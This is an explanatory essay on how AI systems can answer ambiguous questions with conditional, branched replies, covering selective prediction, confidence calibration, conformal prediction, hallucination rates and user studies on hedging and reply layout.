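Leaving out a doubtful branch is a small case of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Cole and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1957 paper by Chow on machines that recognise printed characters. In their notation, the system gives each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$ a score $s(q,a)$ and replies with

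$$\hat{y}_\tau(q) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a s(q,a) & \text{if } \max_a s(q,a) > \tau,\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It gives the highest-scoring answer if the score is above the threshold $\tau$, and abstains ($\varnothing$) if it is not.

Raising the threshold reduces both errors and answers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. Suppose we rank a system's answers to ten questions from most to least confident, and the fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong.

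| Questions answered | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0% |
| Top 6 | 60% | 17% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 40% |

A perfect score would rank the four errors last, keeping risk at zero up to 60% coverage. A useless one would leave risk at around 40% at any threshold. To compare scores with a single number, researchers often set a minimum accuracy and report the highest coverage that meets it. For a minimum accuracy of 80%, this system's coverage is 60%.

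The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the curve unchanged, but a system that reported 90% confidence would now report 45%. Calibration depends on the scores' actual values. A common test sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. Choosing branches requires calibration as well as a good order, because the system has to compare $a_i$ with a fixed value such as 50% or 80%.

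### Measuring confidence on ambiguous questions

In 2023, Cole and colleagues tested which confidence scores work when the question itself may be ambiguous. They used PaLM, then one of Google's largest models, and gave it six worked examples with each question. Three of the examples had ambiguous questions, and in those the reply first wrote out one interpretation and then answered it. PaLM gave one answer with randomness turned off and ten with some randomness. They compared these scores:

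- Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer.
- Repetition is the share of the ten samples that match the non-random answer.
- Diversity is 1 minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples, so it is highest when the samples agree.
- Self-verification shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the proposed answer is true.

For each score, the table gives the highest share of questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions.

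| Score | Clear Google questions, PaLM | AmbigQA, PaLM | AmbigQA, Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| Diversity | 44.8% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| Repetition | 45.4% | 26.2% | 52.9% |
| Self-verification | 9.0% | not tested | not tested |

Repetition had almost no advantage on clear questions but a large one on ambiguous questions, especially with Flan-PaLM. Five samples gave PaLM a coverage of 24.3%, nearly as much as ten samples did. The comparison may somewhat understate how well likelihood works, because the model also wrote out an interpretation, and the probability of a longer text depends partly on its wording. Repetition also had the highest coverage on questions that left out a date, but it was only 13.5%.

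For the 80% accuracy figure here, an answer counted as right if it matched the answer to any listed reading. A stricter rule, which required the answer to fit the reading that PaLM itself had picked, cut coverage with repetition from 26.2% to 20.6%. Neither rule takes into account what a particular user meant, so 80% accuracy does not mean that 80% of askers got what they wanted. If PaLM had read the Louisville question as being about the men's recognised titles all ten times and answered "two" each time, its repetition score would be perfect and its answer would be right under both rules. With the invented shares from earlier, though, that answer would give only half the askers what they wanted.

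### Why samples agree when users do not

Agreement among samples measures what a model tends to write. If the model always answers the same reading of a question, its samples can agree perfectly no matter how many users mean something else.

Saparina and Lapata explain that sampling assumes a model will be less certain when it detects an ambiguity, so different samples should contain different interpretations. This assumption does not hold for a model with a strong default reading.

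A model may favour its usual reading of a question even when the wording rules that reading out. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of AmbigQA questions reworded to specify one reading. Its replies matched the answer to that reading 68.7% of the time and the answer to any listed reading 74.2% of the time. So in roughly one reply in 18, the model gave a valid answer to something the question had not asked. Baan and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the facts to support the other readings. Some of these cases may be annotation errors.

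Training is another likely cause. According to Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reinforcement learning that rewards one correct answer tends to concentrate a model's outputs on its most probable answer. They trained Qwen3-8B this way to diagnose patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. When they sampled three diagnoses per patient, only 50% to 62% of the diagnoses in a set were distinct, depending on the reward.

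Even without that training, sampled frequencies may be inaccurate. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds that next-word probabilities are harder for a model to learn the more evenly they are spread. If this also applies to readings of a question, a model's frequencies will be least reliable for questions with several common meanings, where a conditional answer would be most useful.

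### Building a reply from sampled answers

Baan and colleagues have a model use sampled answers to decide what kind of reply to give. The model answers a question ten times, then gets the question again with those answers and guidance on interpreting them. If the answers contradict each other on the facts, it should abstain. If they respond to different readings of the question, it should ask the user which one they mean, and if they mostly agree, it should answer. After the user replies to a clarifying question, the model samples another ten answers and chooses between answering and abstaining.

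They tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions with a user simulator. Here "options only" means the prompt described the three kinds of reply but included no samples.

| Model | Ordinary reply | Options only | With samples, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

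These accuracies exclude questions the model abstained on, so part of the gain comes from trading coverage for accuracy. Abstention accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen3 models. For Gemini, the strongest of the six models, most of the gain came from a description of the options, and its own samples added only 2.4 points.

The samples were much more useful for identifying hard questions than ambiguous ones. Gemini's ordinary replies were right on 67.3% of the questions it chose to answer directly and only 19.5% of those it abstained from. But 63.9% of the questions on which it asked for clarification were ambiguous, not much more than the 53.6% of those it answered directly.

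Models also made up readings to explain their own mistakes. If the samples named several actors for one role, a model might attribute this to several adaptations of the film, including some that do not exist. Baan and colleagues found that one version of the prompt, which told models to group their answers and consider whether each group fitted a different reading, led to many clarifying questions because models can almost always produce such a reading. A clarifying question about a nonexistent film would puzzle the user, but a conditional answer would be worse because it would state the film's cast.

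Samples are easier to sort when each answer includes the case it applies to. Clarifying questions were generally useful when the answers included phrases such as "in the US" or "in Canada". Asking for short answers cut their length by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, but often removed these phrases. A system might therefore do better to sample full sentences and then shorten the final reply.

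Another way to tell the two kinds of doubt apart is to clarify the question and sample again. If the samples still disagree, the model probably doesn't know the answer. After a clarifying question and answer, the spread of Gemini's answers fell by 54% on average, while that of OLMo3-7B fell by only 1.7%. Baan and colleagues did not let models give conditional answers, though they note that longer answers would fit their method.

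Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use a similar check to decide which answers to keep. One of their examples is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Their method, CircleClar, works as follows:

1. Ask the model several times for every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
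2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 animated film".
3. Put the rewritten question to the model several times.
4. Keep the answer if it is the most common result and its share of the results passes a threshold.

In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar came closest to the set of valid answers the model could give. On the factual questions, it always beat asking for a list.

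The check removes answers that a model cannot reproduce, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. It could also pass a made-up adaptation with a made-up cast, or a rewritten question that reveals the answer.

Tang and colleagues also argue that the right reply depends on how many of the valid answers a model can give. A question with two valid answers may be ambiguous for one model but not for another that can give only one of them. This makes sense as a way to decide which branches to write, but it can fail as a way to decide whether to mention a reading at all. If a model has information about both *Jungle Book* films but only one of the voice actors, it has one answer, so the question does not count as ambiguous for it. If it then replies "Sterling Holloway" with no condition, everyone who meant the 2016 film gets a wrong answer stated with confidence. "Sterling Holloway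 in the 1967 film" would avoid that error without requiring the other actor's name.

### How sure each branch should sound

A reader who knows which interpretation they mean needs to know how likely the answer is to be right under that interpretation. In the invented example, the second branch has a 24% chance of being both meant and right (0.3 × 0.8). A reply that gave 24% as its confidence would discourage people who meant the second interpretation from relying on the answer, even though it is 80% likely to be right for them.

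Most methods for listing answers with confidences produce the combined number. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence $q_i$ for each, using the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of answers and $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part rewards right answers and the second penalises confidences that are too high or too low. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50%. Reporting the true chance is therefore the best policy.

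In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If only one diagnosis can be right, these numbers leave no room for a fourth. Percentages like these suit a doctor who does not know which illness the patient has. They suit the Louisville question less well, since the asker usually knows which team they mean.

Training on sets also made the first answer less accurate. On the medical questions, accuracy for the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The average number of correct diagnoses per set rose to 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. A developer who trains a model to list alternatives should check that its most likely answer does not get worse.

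A system can estimate its confidence in a single branch by spelling out that reading of the question, answering it several times, and counting how often it gets the same answer. Step 3 of CircleClar already produces this number. It would still need calibrating on clear questions with known answers, because a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time may be right much less often. The reply can then hedge only the weak branch and state the others plainly, since a general warning that "some of this may be wrong" doesn't help the reader decide which branch to check.

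### Sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how many answers to list. It starts with $n$ questions whose right answers are known and a target error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%.

1. For each known question, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives the right answer. High scores mean that the model thought the truth unlikely.
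2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 known questions and a 10% error rate, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every answer it gives a probability of at least 15%. On average, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time if the new questions come from the same source as the known ones. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though poor probabilities make the lists longer.

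A conditional answer looks a lot like such a list. A developer could collect questions along with what each asker meant, and use conformal prediction to choose which readings to cover. With a 15% cutoff, the answer to the invented question would include the readings at 60% and 30% and drop the one at 10%. This would cover the intended reading for 90% of askers, but only 78% would get a right answer, since some of the answers are wrong. Including all three branches would raise that to only 83%, so no choice among them could give 90% of askers a right answer.

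The main obstacle is that developers seldom know how many people mean each reading. AmbigQA can't supply these numbers because, as Baan and colleagues point out, nobody can now recover what the original askers wanted. A system calibrated on randomly chosen AmbigQA readings would meet its target on the annotators' lists, but it would probably give real users too many rare readings, such as the London premiere of *Harry Potter*.

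Users' replies to clarifying questions would be better evidence, though they would leave out everyone who gave up instead of replying. They would also go out of date; for example, what people mean by "the new *Fallout* game" changes when another one comes out. The guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the old ones.

The guarantee is also an average, so a system can meet it overall while falling short on some kinds of questions. If half the questions were about sports and half about benefits, a system could meet a 90% target by including the right reading for 99% of the sports questions and only 81% of the benefits questions.

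Conformal lists and conditional answers also differ in meaning. A conformal list is a claim that one of its members is probably right, so wrong members are expected, and adding a weak one makes the list longer but can only help it reach its target. In a conditional answer, every branch is presented as true under its condition, so adding a weak branch can make the answer false. Puri and colleagues describe their method as closely related to conformal prediction, but it lists a fixed number of the most likely answers and does not guarantee how often the truth will be among them.

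### Confident errors inside a branch

A conditional answer that covers every reading can still be wrong about the facts, and current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of hard factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, a group that also includes partial answers and admissions that the model does not know. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, and is by itself a poor guide to how often the model is wrong overall.

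The table combines the benchmark's current results with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published scores, which are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
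|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not stated | 59% | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | 50% | ≈17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | ≈5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ≈48% | 4% | ≈2% |

If the branches of a conditional answer were as hard as these questions, Fable would answer far more of them correctly than Carbon, but it would also make more false statements, an average of about 0.36 per three-branch reply compared with 0.14 for Carbon. Using the same values as before, Carbon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for questions about medicine doses, but it probably isn't for questions about basketball titles.

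Everyday questions would produce fewer errors than this benchmark does, since it leaves out questions that most models get right. It also tests what models can recall, whereas a search assistant can look things up. But Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the ambiguous questions for this version, so few of the errors should be due to ambiguity, and splitting the questions into readings would have prevented few of them. A conditional answer may even make factual errors harder to notice, because a reply that separates two readings looks well researched.

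Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones give models a reason to attempt every question, even by guessing. IntentRL's reward for ambiguous questions also ignores wrong answers, so it gives models the same reason to add branches they doubt. If a wrong branch lost as many points as a right one gained, as in the benchmark's own score, a model would gain nothing on average by adding a branch it expected to be wrong half the time.

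## Wording the branches so that readers find and understand theirs

A conditional answer can include the right branch and still fail, because the reader stops too early or does not recognise the condition as theirs. Here is a bad reply to the question of how many basketball championships Louisville has won:

> I'm not sure, but Louisville may have zero, two, three or five titles. If the vacatur is disregarded, the men's figure is three. If it is applied, the figure is two. If the NAIB and NIT are included, it could be five. If you mean the women's team, I think it is zero. Which interpretation did you have in mind?

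Every branch is defensible. But someone who wants the men's official total has to get past five numbers to reach it, and has to know what a vacatur is. This version is better:

> Louisville's men's team has two NCAA titles, from 1980 and 1986. It also won in 2013, but the NCAA later took that title away, so some people count three. The women's team has none.

A limited search found no controlled study of people reading branched chatbot replies like these. The reasons for preferring the second reply come from related experiments in which people read hedged AI answers, chose from lists of possible labels, or compared descriptions of different replies.

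*One vs. Many* (2024), by Yoonjoo Lee and six others, comes closest to testing conditional answers. People read one or several AI-written passages, which could contradict each other. Contradictions lowered readers' opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information, most of all when they read two passages. The passages didn't state conditions, so readers had to decide which one to believe. It is easier to decide which branch of a conditional answer applies to you.

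### Putting the likeliest reading first

The bad reply opens with four numbers without indicating which one most people want. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the same problem with prediction sets, the lists of possible answers that conformal prediction produces. A bare set does not show which answers are more credible. People tend to use a set either to check a guess they already have or to narrow their options.

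In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label 16 photos each. Some saw no AI suggestions, some saw the AI's top guess, some saw its top ten, and some saw a prediction set. The single guess and the ten guesses were shown with the AI's confidence in each, but the prediction sets were not. On distorted photos that the AI still found easy, people who saw ten guesses were right 85.7% of the time, compared with 79.5% for people who saw prediction sets, although both displays were equally likely to contain the right label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores may have made the lists easier to use.

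Showing people the right answer often did not lead them to choose it. When people mislabeled an undistorted photo, the right label was on the screen 60% of the time for those with prediction sets and 80% of the time for those with ten guesses.

Choosing a branch is easier than labeling a photo, because the asker usually knows what they meant, while the labeler doesn't know the answer. The order of the branches still matters for readers who stop early. Suppose a fifth of readers read only the first branch, and take the invented shares from earlier (50% for the men's recognised titles, 30% for all the men's titles and 20% for the women's). Putting the recognised titles first leaves 10% of all readers without their answer, compared with 16% if the women's titles come first.

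Within a branch, it seems safer to put the condition before the answer. A hurried reader could take only the number from "Two, for the men's team", but would see which team it applies to before reaching the number in "The men's team has two". The order matters more for medicine doses, where a parent who stops after "Adults can take" at least knows that the dose is for adults.

Numbers without conditions can also make a system seem to contradict itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed people thinking aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT, and identified inconsistencies as one of three features likely to affect how much people rely on a model. One participant reported trusting ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. "Zero, two, three or five" could cause the same reaction, but attaching each number to a team removes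 the apparent contradiction.

### Naming conditions in terms the asker can check

A condition works only if the asker can tell whether it applies to them. The dataset in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* has many good and bad examples, because its editors had to reduce each reading to an option of about three or four words. They started from drafts by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and revised 72% of them.

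The question of who is the longest-serving manager in the Premier League has good options, time and number of games, because anyone who asks can choose between them. But for "Who is the current chairman of African Union commission?", the options are "4th, 3rd, or 2nd", and the editors left this draft unchanged. Someone who has to ask who the chairman is is unlikely to know his number in the sequence. A model trained on the dataset instead gave "2017 or 2012", the years in which the fourth and third chairmen took office. That is more useful, but it was automatically scored as wrong because it did not match the reference.

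| Question | Condition that is hard to check | Condition that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many titles does Louisville have? | If the vacatur is applied | Leaving out 2013, which the NCAA took away |
| When did the £20 note come out? | Series F, E variant or E | The note with Adam Smith, Edward Elgar or Michael Faraday on it |
| Who is the chairman of the African Union Commission? | The 4th, 3rd or 2nd | The one who took office in 2017 or 2012 |
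| How much of this medicine can I take? | If you have renal impairment | If a doctor has told you that your kidneys don't work well |

Conditions are easier to apply when they refer to something the asker can see, remember or look up quickly. When the asker can't be expected to have heard of the complication, the condition has to explain it. The better Louisville reply therefore uses 18 words to explain the 2013 title. Those words help someone who has never heard of the ruling, and anyone who has can easily skip them.

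Conditions should also differ visibly from each other. In AmbigQA, most readings of a question about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* begin "how long do contestants get to answer" and differ only at the end. The options in the clarifying question are just "a typical question", "a final jeopardy question" and so on, which a reader can compare much faster.

### Hearing "if" as "only if"

People often take "if A, then B" to mean that B is true only if A is. Linguists call this conditional perfection. The standard example comes from a 1971 paper by Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky: "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most listeners conclude that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn, although the sentence doesn't rule out getting it anyway.

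In a conditional answer, the inference that other conditions have different answers is usually harmless or even helpful. "If you mean the men's team, two" correctly suggests that the women's total is different. But the inference can mislead readers when several conditions lead to the same answer. "If you mean the country of Georgia, it is in the northern hemisphere" wrongly suggests that the US state isn't. In such cases, the system should drop the condition.

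The inference does more harm in questions about rules, like Ann's question about the funeral payment. Someone who receives Pension Credit may give up after reading "You may qualify if you receive Universal Credit," although Pension Credit can also qualify them. "If you receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or another qualifying benefit" avoids this. Warnings carry the same risk. "Don't take ibuprofen if you have kidney disease" is good advice, but it could suggest that everyone else can take it, including people with stomach ulcers.

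A writer can check for this by asking, for each branch of the form "if A, then B", whether B holds only when A does. If B can also hold without A, the reply needs to mention the other ways to reach B, or at least say that there are some. The inference is probably weaker when the other branches are right next to the first, since they state what happens when its condition fails. The inference is therefore most dangerous in replies that have only one branch or that leave out a rare reading without saying so.

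### Keeping hedges apart from conditions

"I think the women's team has none" and "If you mean the women's team, none" express different kinds of doubt. The first is a hedge, which means the answer may be wrong and the reader should check it. The second is a condition, which means the answer applies only if the reader meant the women's team. The bad reply opens with "I'm not sure", which suggests that the system lacked the facts, when the problem was a detail missing from the question.

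Readers do seem to take a hedge as a comment on the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked people why an AI search engine had expressed uncertainty. Most said that it had been unable to answer, for example because it found no answer or conflicting ones, and some said that the question was hard. None of the explanations Kim and colleagues list is that the question had more than one meaning. (The questions in the study were clear, so this is only indirect evidence.)

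In the main experiment, 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the replies included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

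| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, but also made them less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and these were not statistically significant.

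These gains depend on how often the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have them. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, hedging at random would help only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. With impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 43%. Based on these rough figures from an exploratory analysis, a system with mostly reliable branches should probably hedge only the weak ones.

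Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied what happens when the wording matches the model's confidence. They asked 301 people to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right, based only on its explanations. Much of the model's information about its own accuracy did not reach them. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only about 59% to 60% of the time.

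Explanations narrowed this gap when they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated this effect from existing cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, not from a new experiment. On the multiple-choice questions, better wording did not make people's own final answers more accurate, probably because few people knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Hedging a doubtful branch may likewise warn readers but leave them to look elsewhere for a better answer.

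People also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than an answer with no explanation. Yet the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A weak branch with a long explanation could therefore look more reliable than a solid branch with none. The women's branch in the Louisville reply doesn't need the story of the two lost finals. If the system doubts a branch, it should add a hedge instead of extra background.

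The position of the hedge matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on stated relations and on the whole output. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more. The other two lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they relied on the marks instead of checking. One hedge per branch would cover more than a relation but less than the whole output, so it is hard to say which of these effects it would have.

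People do not necessarily dislike advice that falls short of a single firm answer. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which people received advice before predicting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advice that gave a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they tended to prefer the advisor who gave uncertain advice. The reaction to "not sure" fits Kim and colleagues' finding that "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system.

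A conditional answer can follow the same pattern by stating several answers confidently and without apology, as in "Two, or three if you count 2013." The studies were about forecasts, though, where people expect some uncertainty. They may be less patient when they ask for a fact that they assume has one answer.

### How many branches to show

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* provides the most direct evidence on what people prefer. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three crowd workers chose between getting answers to every reading and answering a clarifying question first. The majority preferred the clarifying question on 59 questions and the full set of answers on 33, with no majority on the other 8. All three workers chose the clarifying question on 23 questions. They all chose the full set on 5, and none of those 5 had more than three readings.

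The workers compared descriptions of the two approaches and did not need the answers themselves. They did not have to reply to a clarifying question and wait, and nobody measured whether they could find the right branch in a list. Those who liked the clarifying question called it easy and concise, while those who liked the full set found it more specific and clearer. The full set also repeated most of the question for every interpretation, which a well-written conditional answer would not do.

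The sample contained equal numbers of questions with two, three, four, five and more than five readings, so 60% had at least four. Ambiguous questions usually have fewer readings. Baan and colleagues report an average of 3.17 in AmbigQA's development set. The difference probably did not affect the result much, because support for the clarifying question was about the same however many readings there were.

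The limit of three readings is based on just five questions, those on which support for the full set was unanimous. All five were among the 40 questions with two or three readings. If unanimous support were equally likely at any number of readings, that would happen only about 1% of the time, so the pattern is probably real. Much of the disagreement may still be a matter of taste. The totals are close to what we would see if, on every question, each worker had a 56% chance of preferring the clarifying question, 38% of preferring the full set and 6% of having no preference. This would fit Saparina and Lapata's view that no single format is best for all users.

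Research on search engines gives some support for offering more than two options. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings of the clarifying questions that Microsoft's Bing shows with two to five clickable options. In one dataset, raters judged 65% of questions with two options to be good, compared with 75% for three, 84% for four and 85% for five. In another, questions with two options were again rated worst, but those with three were rated best.

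Two options often leave out what the person wants. But an option is a few words with no answer attached, so a fifth option adds much less reading than a fifth branch. The data also don't come from an experiment that varied the number of options for the same query, and queries with five options may differ from queries with two in other ways. The data support mentioning enough interpretations for people to find theirs, which a reply can do without answering each one in full.

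Experiments with prediction sets support using short lists whose length varies. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people identified objects in photos, emotions in online comments and types of names in sentences. Some participants always saw the AI's top three labels, while others saw a set that was larger when the AI was less certain. Participants who saw the varying sets gave more correct answers in all three tasks.

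| Help with identifying emotions | Average number of labels | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top three | 3 | 55.4% |
| Varying sets, less efficient method | 2.77 | 56.9% |
| Varying sets, standard method | 2.49 | 59.1% |

People did best when the set had only one label. This is partly because those items were easier for both the AI and people, but the sets also helped most on those items, compared with the other displays. The two versions of the varying sets had similar accuracy at any given size, but the less efficient method did worse overall because it produced fewer single-label sets. Varying sets did not consistently save time.

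This suggests that conditional answers should not have a fixed number of branches. A clear question should get one answer, and most ambiguous ones two or three. The better Louisville reply drops the branch for the NAIB and NIT titles, because hardly anyone means them and every other reader would have to read past it.

Large sets of options are hard to search. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people labeling difficult undistorted photos were right 74.2% of the time with smaller sets of options and 52.8% with larger ones. The photos with larger sets were also harder for the AI, so set size was not the only cause.

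### Ending with a question

A closing question is useful when the user's response would let the system add something. The bad reply already gives an answer for every reading it mentions, so the better reply leaves out the closing question. A user who responded "the men's official total" would get "two" again.

A follow-up question makes more sense when the reply covers only the main readings or when an exact answer depends on a detail with many possible values. A reply about a medicine could give the adult dose, say that children need less and end with "How old is the child, and how much do they weigh?" Someone asking about an adult can ignore the question, but would have had to answer it first if it had come before the dose.

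A clarifying question should be specific. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people find specific questions more useful than generic ones. Raters judged 94% of "What would you like to know about...?" questions to be good in one dataset and 75% in the other. For "What are you trying to do?", the figures were 0% and 100%, so the ratings for individual wordings are not reliable. In any case, "Which interpretation did you have in mind?" is a poor question to ask a user who wants to know about basketball, because it makes them think about interpretations. "Are you asking about the men's or the women's team?" is better because they can answer it in one word.

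A short conditional answer that ends with one specific question might satisfy both the crowd workers who wanted brevity and interaction and those who wanted everything stated. Their test did not include this option.

### Prose, lists, tables and expandable text

None of these experiments compared layouts for the same conditional answer, so choosing a layout is mostly a matter of judgment. Two or three short branches fit well in ordinary sentences. "Contestants get five seconds for a typical question and 30 seconds for Final Jeopardy" is easy to follow, and a bulleted list would only spread it out. Sentences can also show how the readings are related, as the better Louisville reply does with the 2013 title.

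A list is more useful when each branch needs a sentence or more, or when the reader has to act on only one branch. Each item should start with its condition, so that the reader can find the right one by scanning the first few words. Items that all start with "If you are asking about" are slower to scan because the reader has to get past the same words each time.

A table works well when a question leaves out two separate details, because the reader can pick a row for one and a column for the other.

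| | Official titles | Titles won on the court |
|---|---|---|
| Men's team | 2 | 3 |
| Women's team | 0 | 0 |

This is too elaborate for three numbers about one university, and it doesn't explain why the men's totals differ. It would work better for someone comparing ten universities.

Expandable text keeps a reply short by hiding branches until the reader clicks, but people may not click. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw the AI's replies clicked on a linked source for only about 31% to 35% of the questions, although they said they had used the links for 64% to 72%. Some apparently read only the link titles. A hidden branch differs from a source, but a label such as "Other interpretations" would probably attract few clicks. The label "Women's team: no titles" gives even readers who don't click the condition and the answer, and the hidden text can hold the details.

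Warnings and conditions that affect safety should stay visible, as should any branch that readers may not know they need, such as the lower dose for people with kidney disease. Expandable text may also disappear when someone copies the reply into an email, and a voice assistant can't use it. In speech, it is probably best to give the most likely branch with its condition, then name the other reading and offer to answer it: "Louisville's men have two official titles. Do you want the women's total too?"

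## Testing whether conditional answers prevent errors or shift work to the user

A conditional answer has done its job if people leave with the right answer to the question they meant. A test needs at least three measures:

- The confident error rate is the share of users who leave with an answer that is wrong for what they meant, and who believe it.
- The wrong-branch rate is the share of users who had the right branch in front of them but took their answer from another.
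- The time runs from sending the question to having an answer, including any follow-up turns.

A test should also count the people who give up before reaching an answer. If it counts only wrong answers, a reply that drives users away would appear to prevent errors.

### An invented case with 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people ask a question with two readings, A and B, and 700 of them mean A. Answering only A misleads the other 300. Suppose a conditional answer adds about 40 words, which take each person 10 seconds to read, and 5% of readers follow the wrong branch. It then misleads 50 people instead of 300, preventing 250 errors and adding 10,000 seconds of reading, or 40 seconds per error prevented.

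| Users who mean A | Misled by the single answer | Misled by the conditional answer | Extra reading per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 50 | 40 seconds |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 67 seconds |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 200 seconds |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | No errors avoided |

If $b$ is the share of users who mean B, $m$ the share who take the wrong branch and $t$ the extra reading time in seconds, a conditional answer adds $t/(b-m)$ seconds of reading for each error it prevents. Forty seconds is a short time to spend preventing a wrong medicine dose, but it is probably too long for a basketball statistic that someone looked up out of curiosity.

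The totals don't show who gains and who loses. In the 70% case, the conditional answer helps 285 of the 300 people who meant B, but 35 people who meant A take the wrong branch when the single answer would have been right for them. The people who meant A also do 70% of the extra reading without benefiting from it. In the 95% case, the conditional answer helps about 48 people and leads about 48 others to the wrong branch.

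Putting the most likely reading first should reduce these errors. If 2% of those who mean A and 12% of those who mean B make an error, there are still 50 errors when 70% of people mean A, but 25 when 95% do. Avoiding each error in the 95% case would still take 400 seconds of reading.

The 5% is a guess. People do a similar task when they follow instructions on a paper questionnaire to skip questions after a certain answer. *Influence of Type of Question on Skip Pattern Compliance in Self-Administered Questionnaires* describes a test in which two new visual designs significantly reduced failures to skip. The wrong-branch rate for conditional answers probably depends on layout too, so a badly laid-out reply would not be a fair test of the format.

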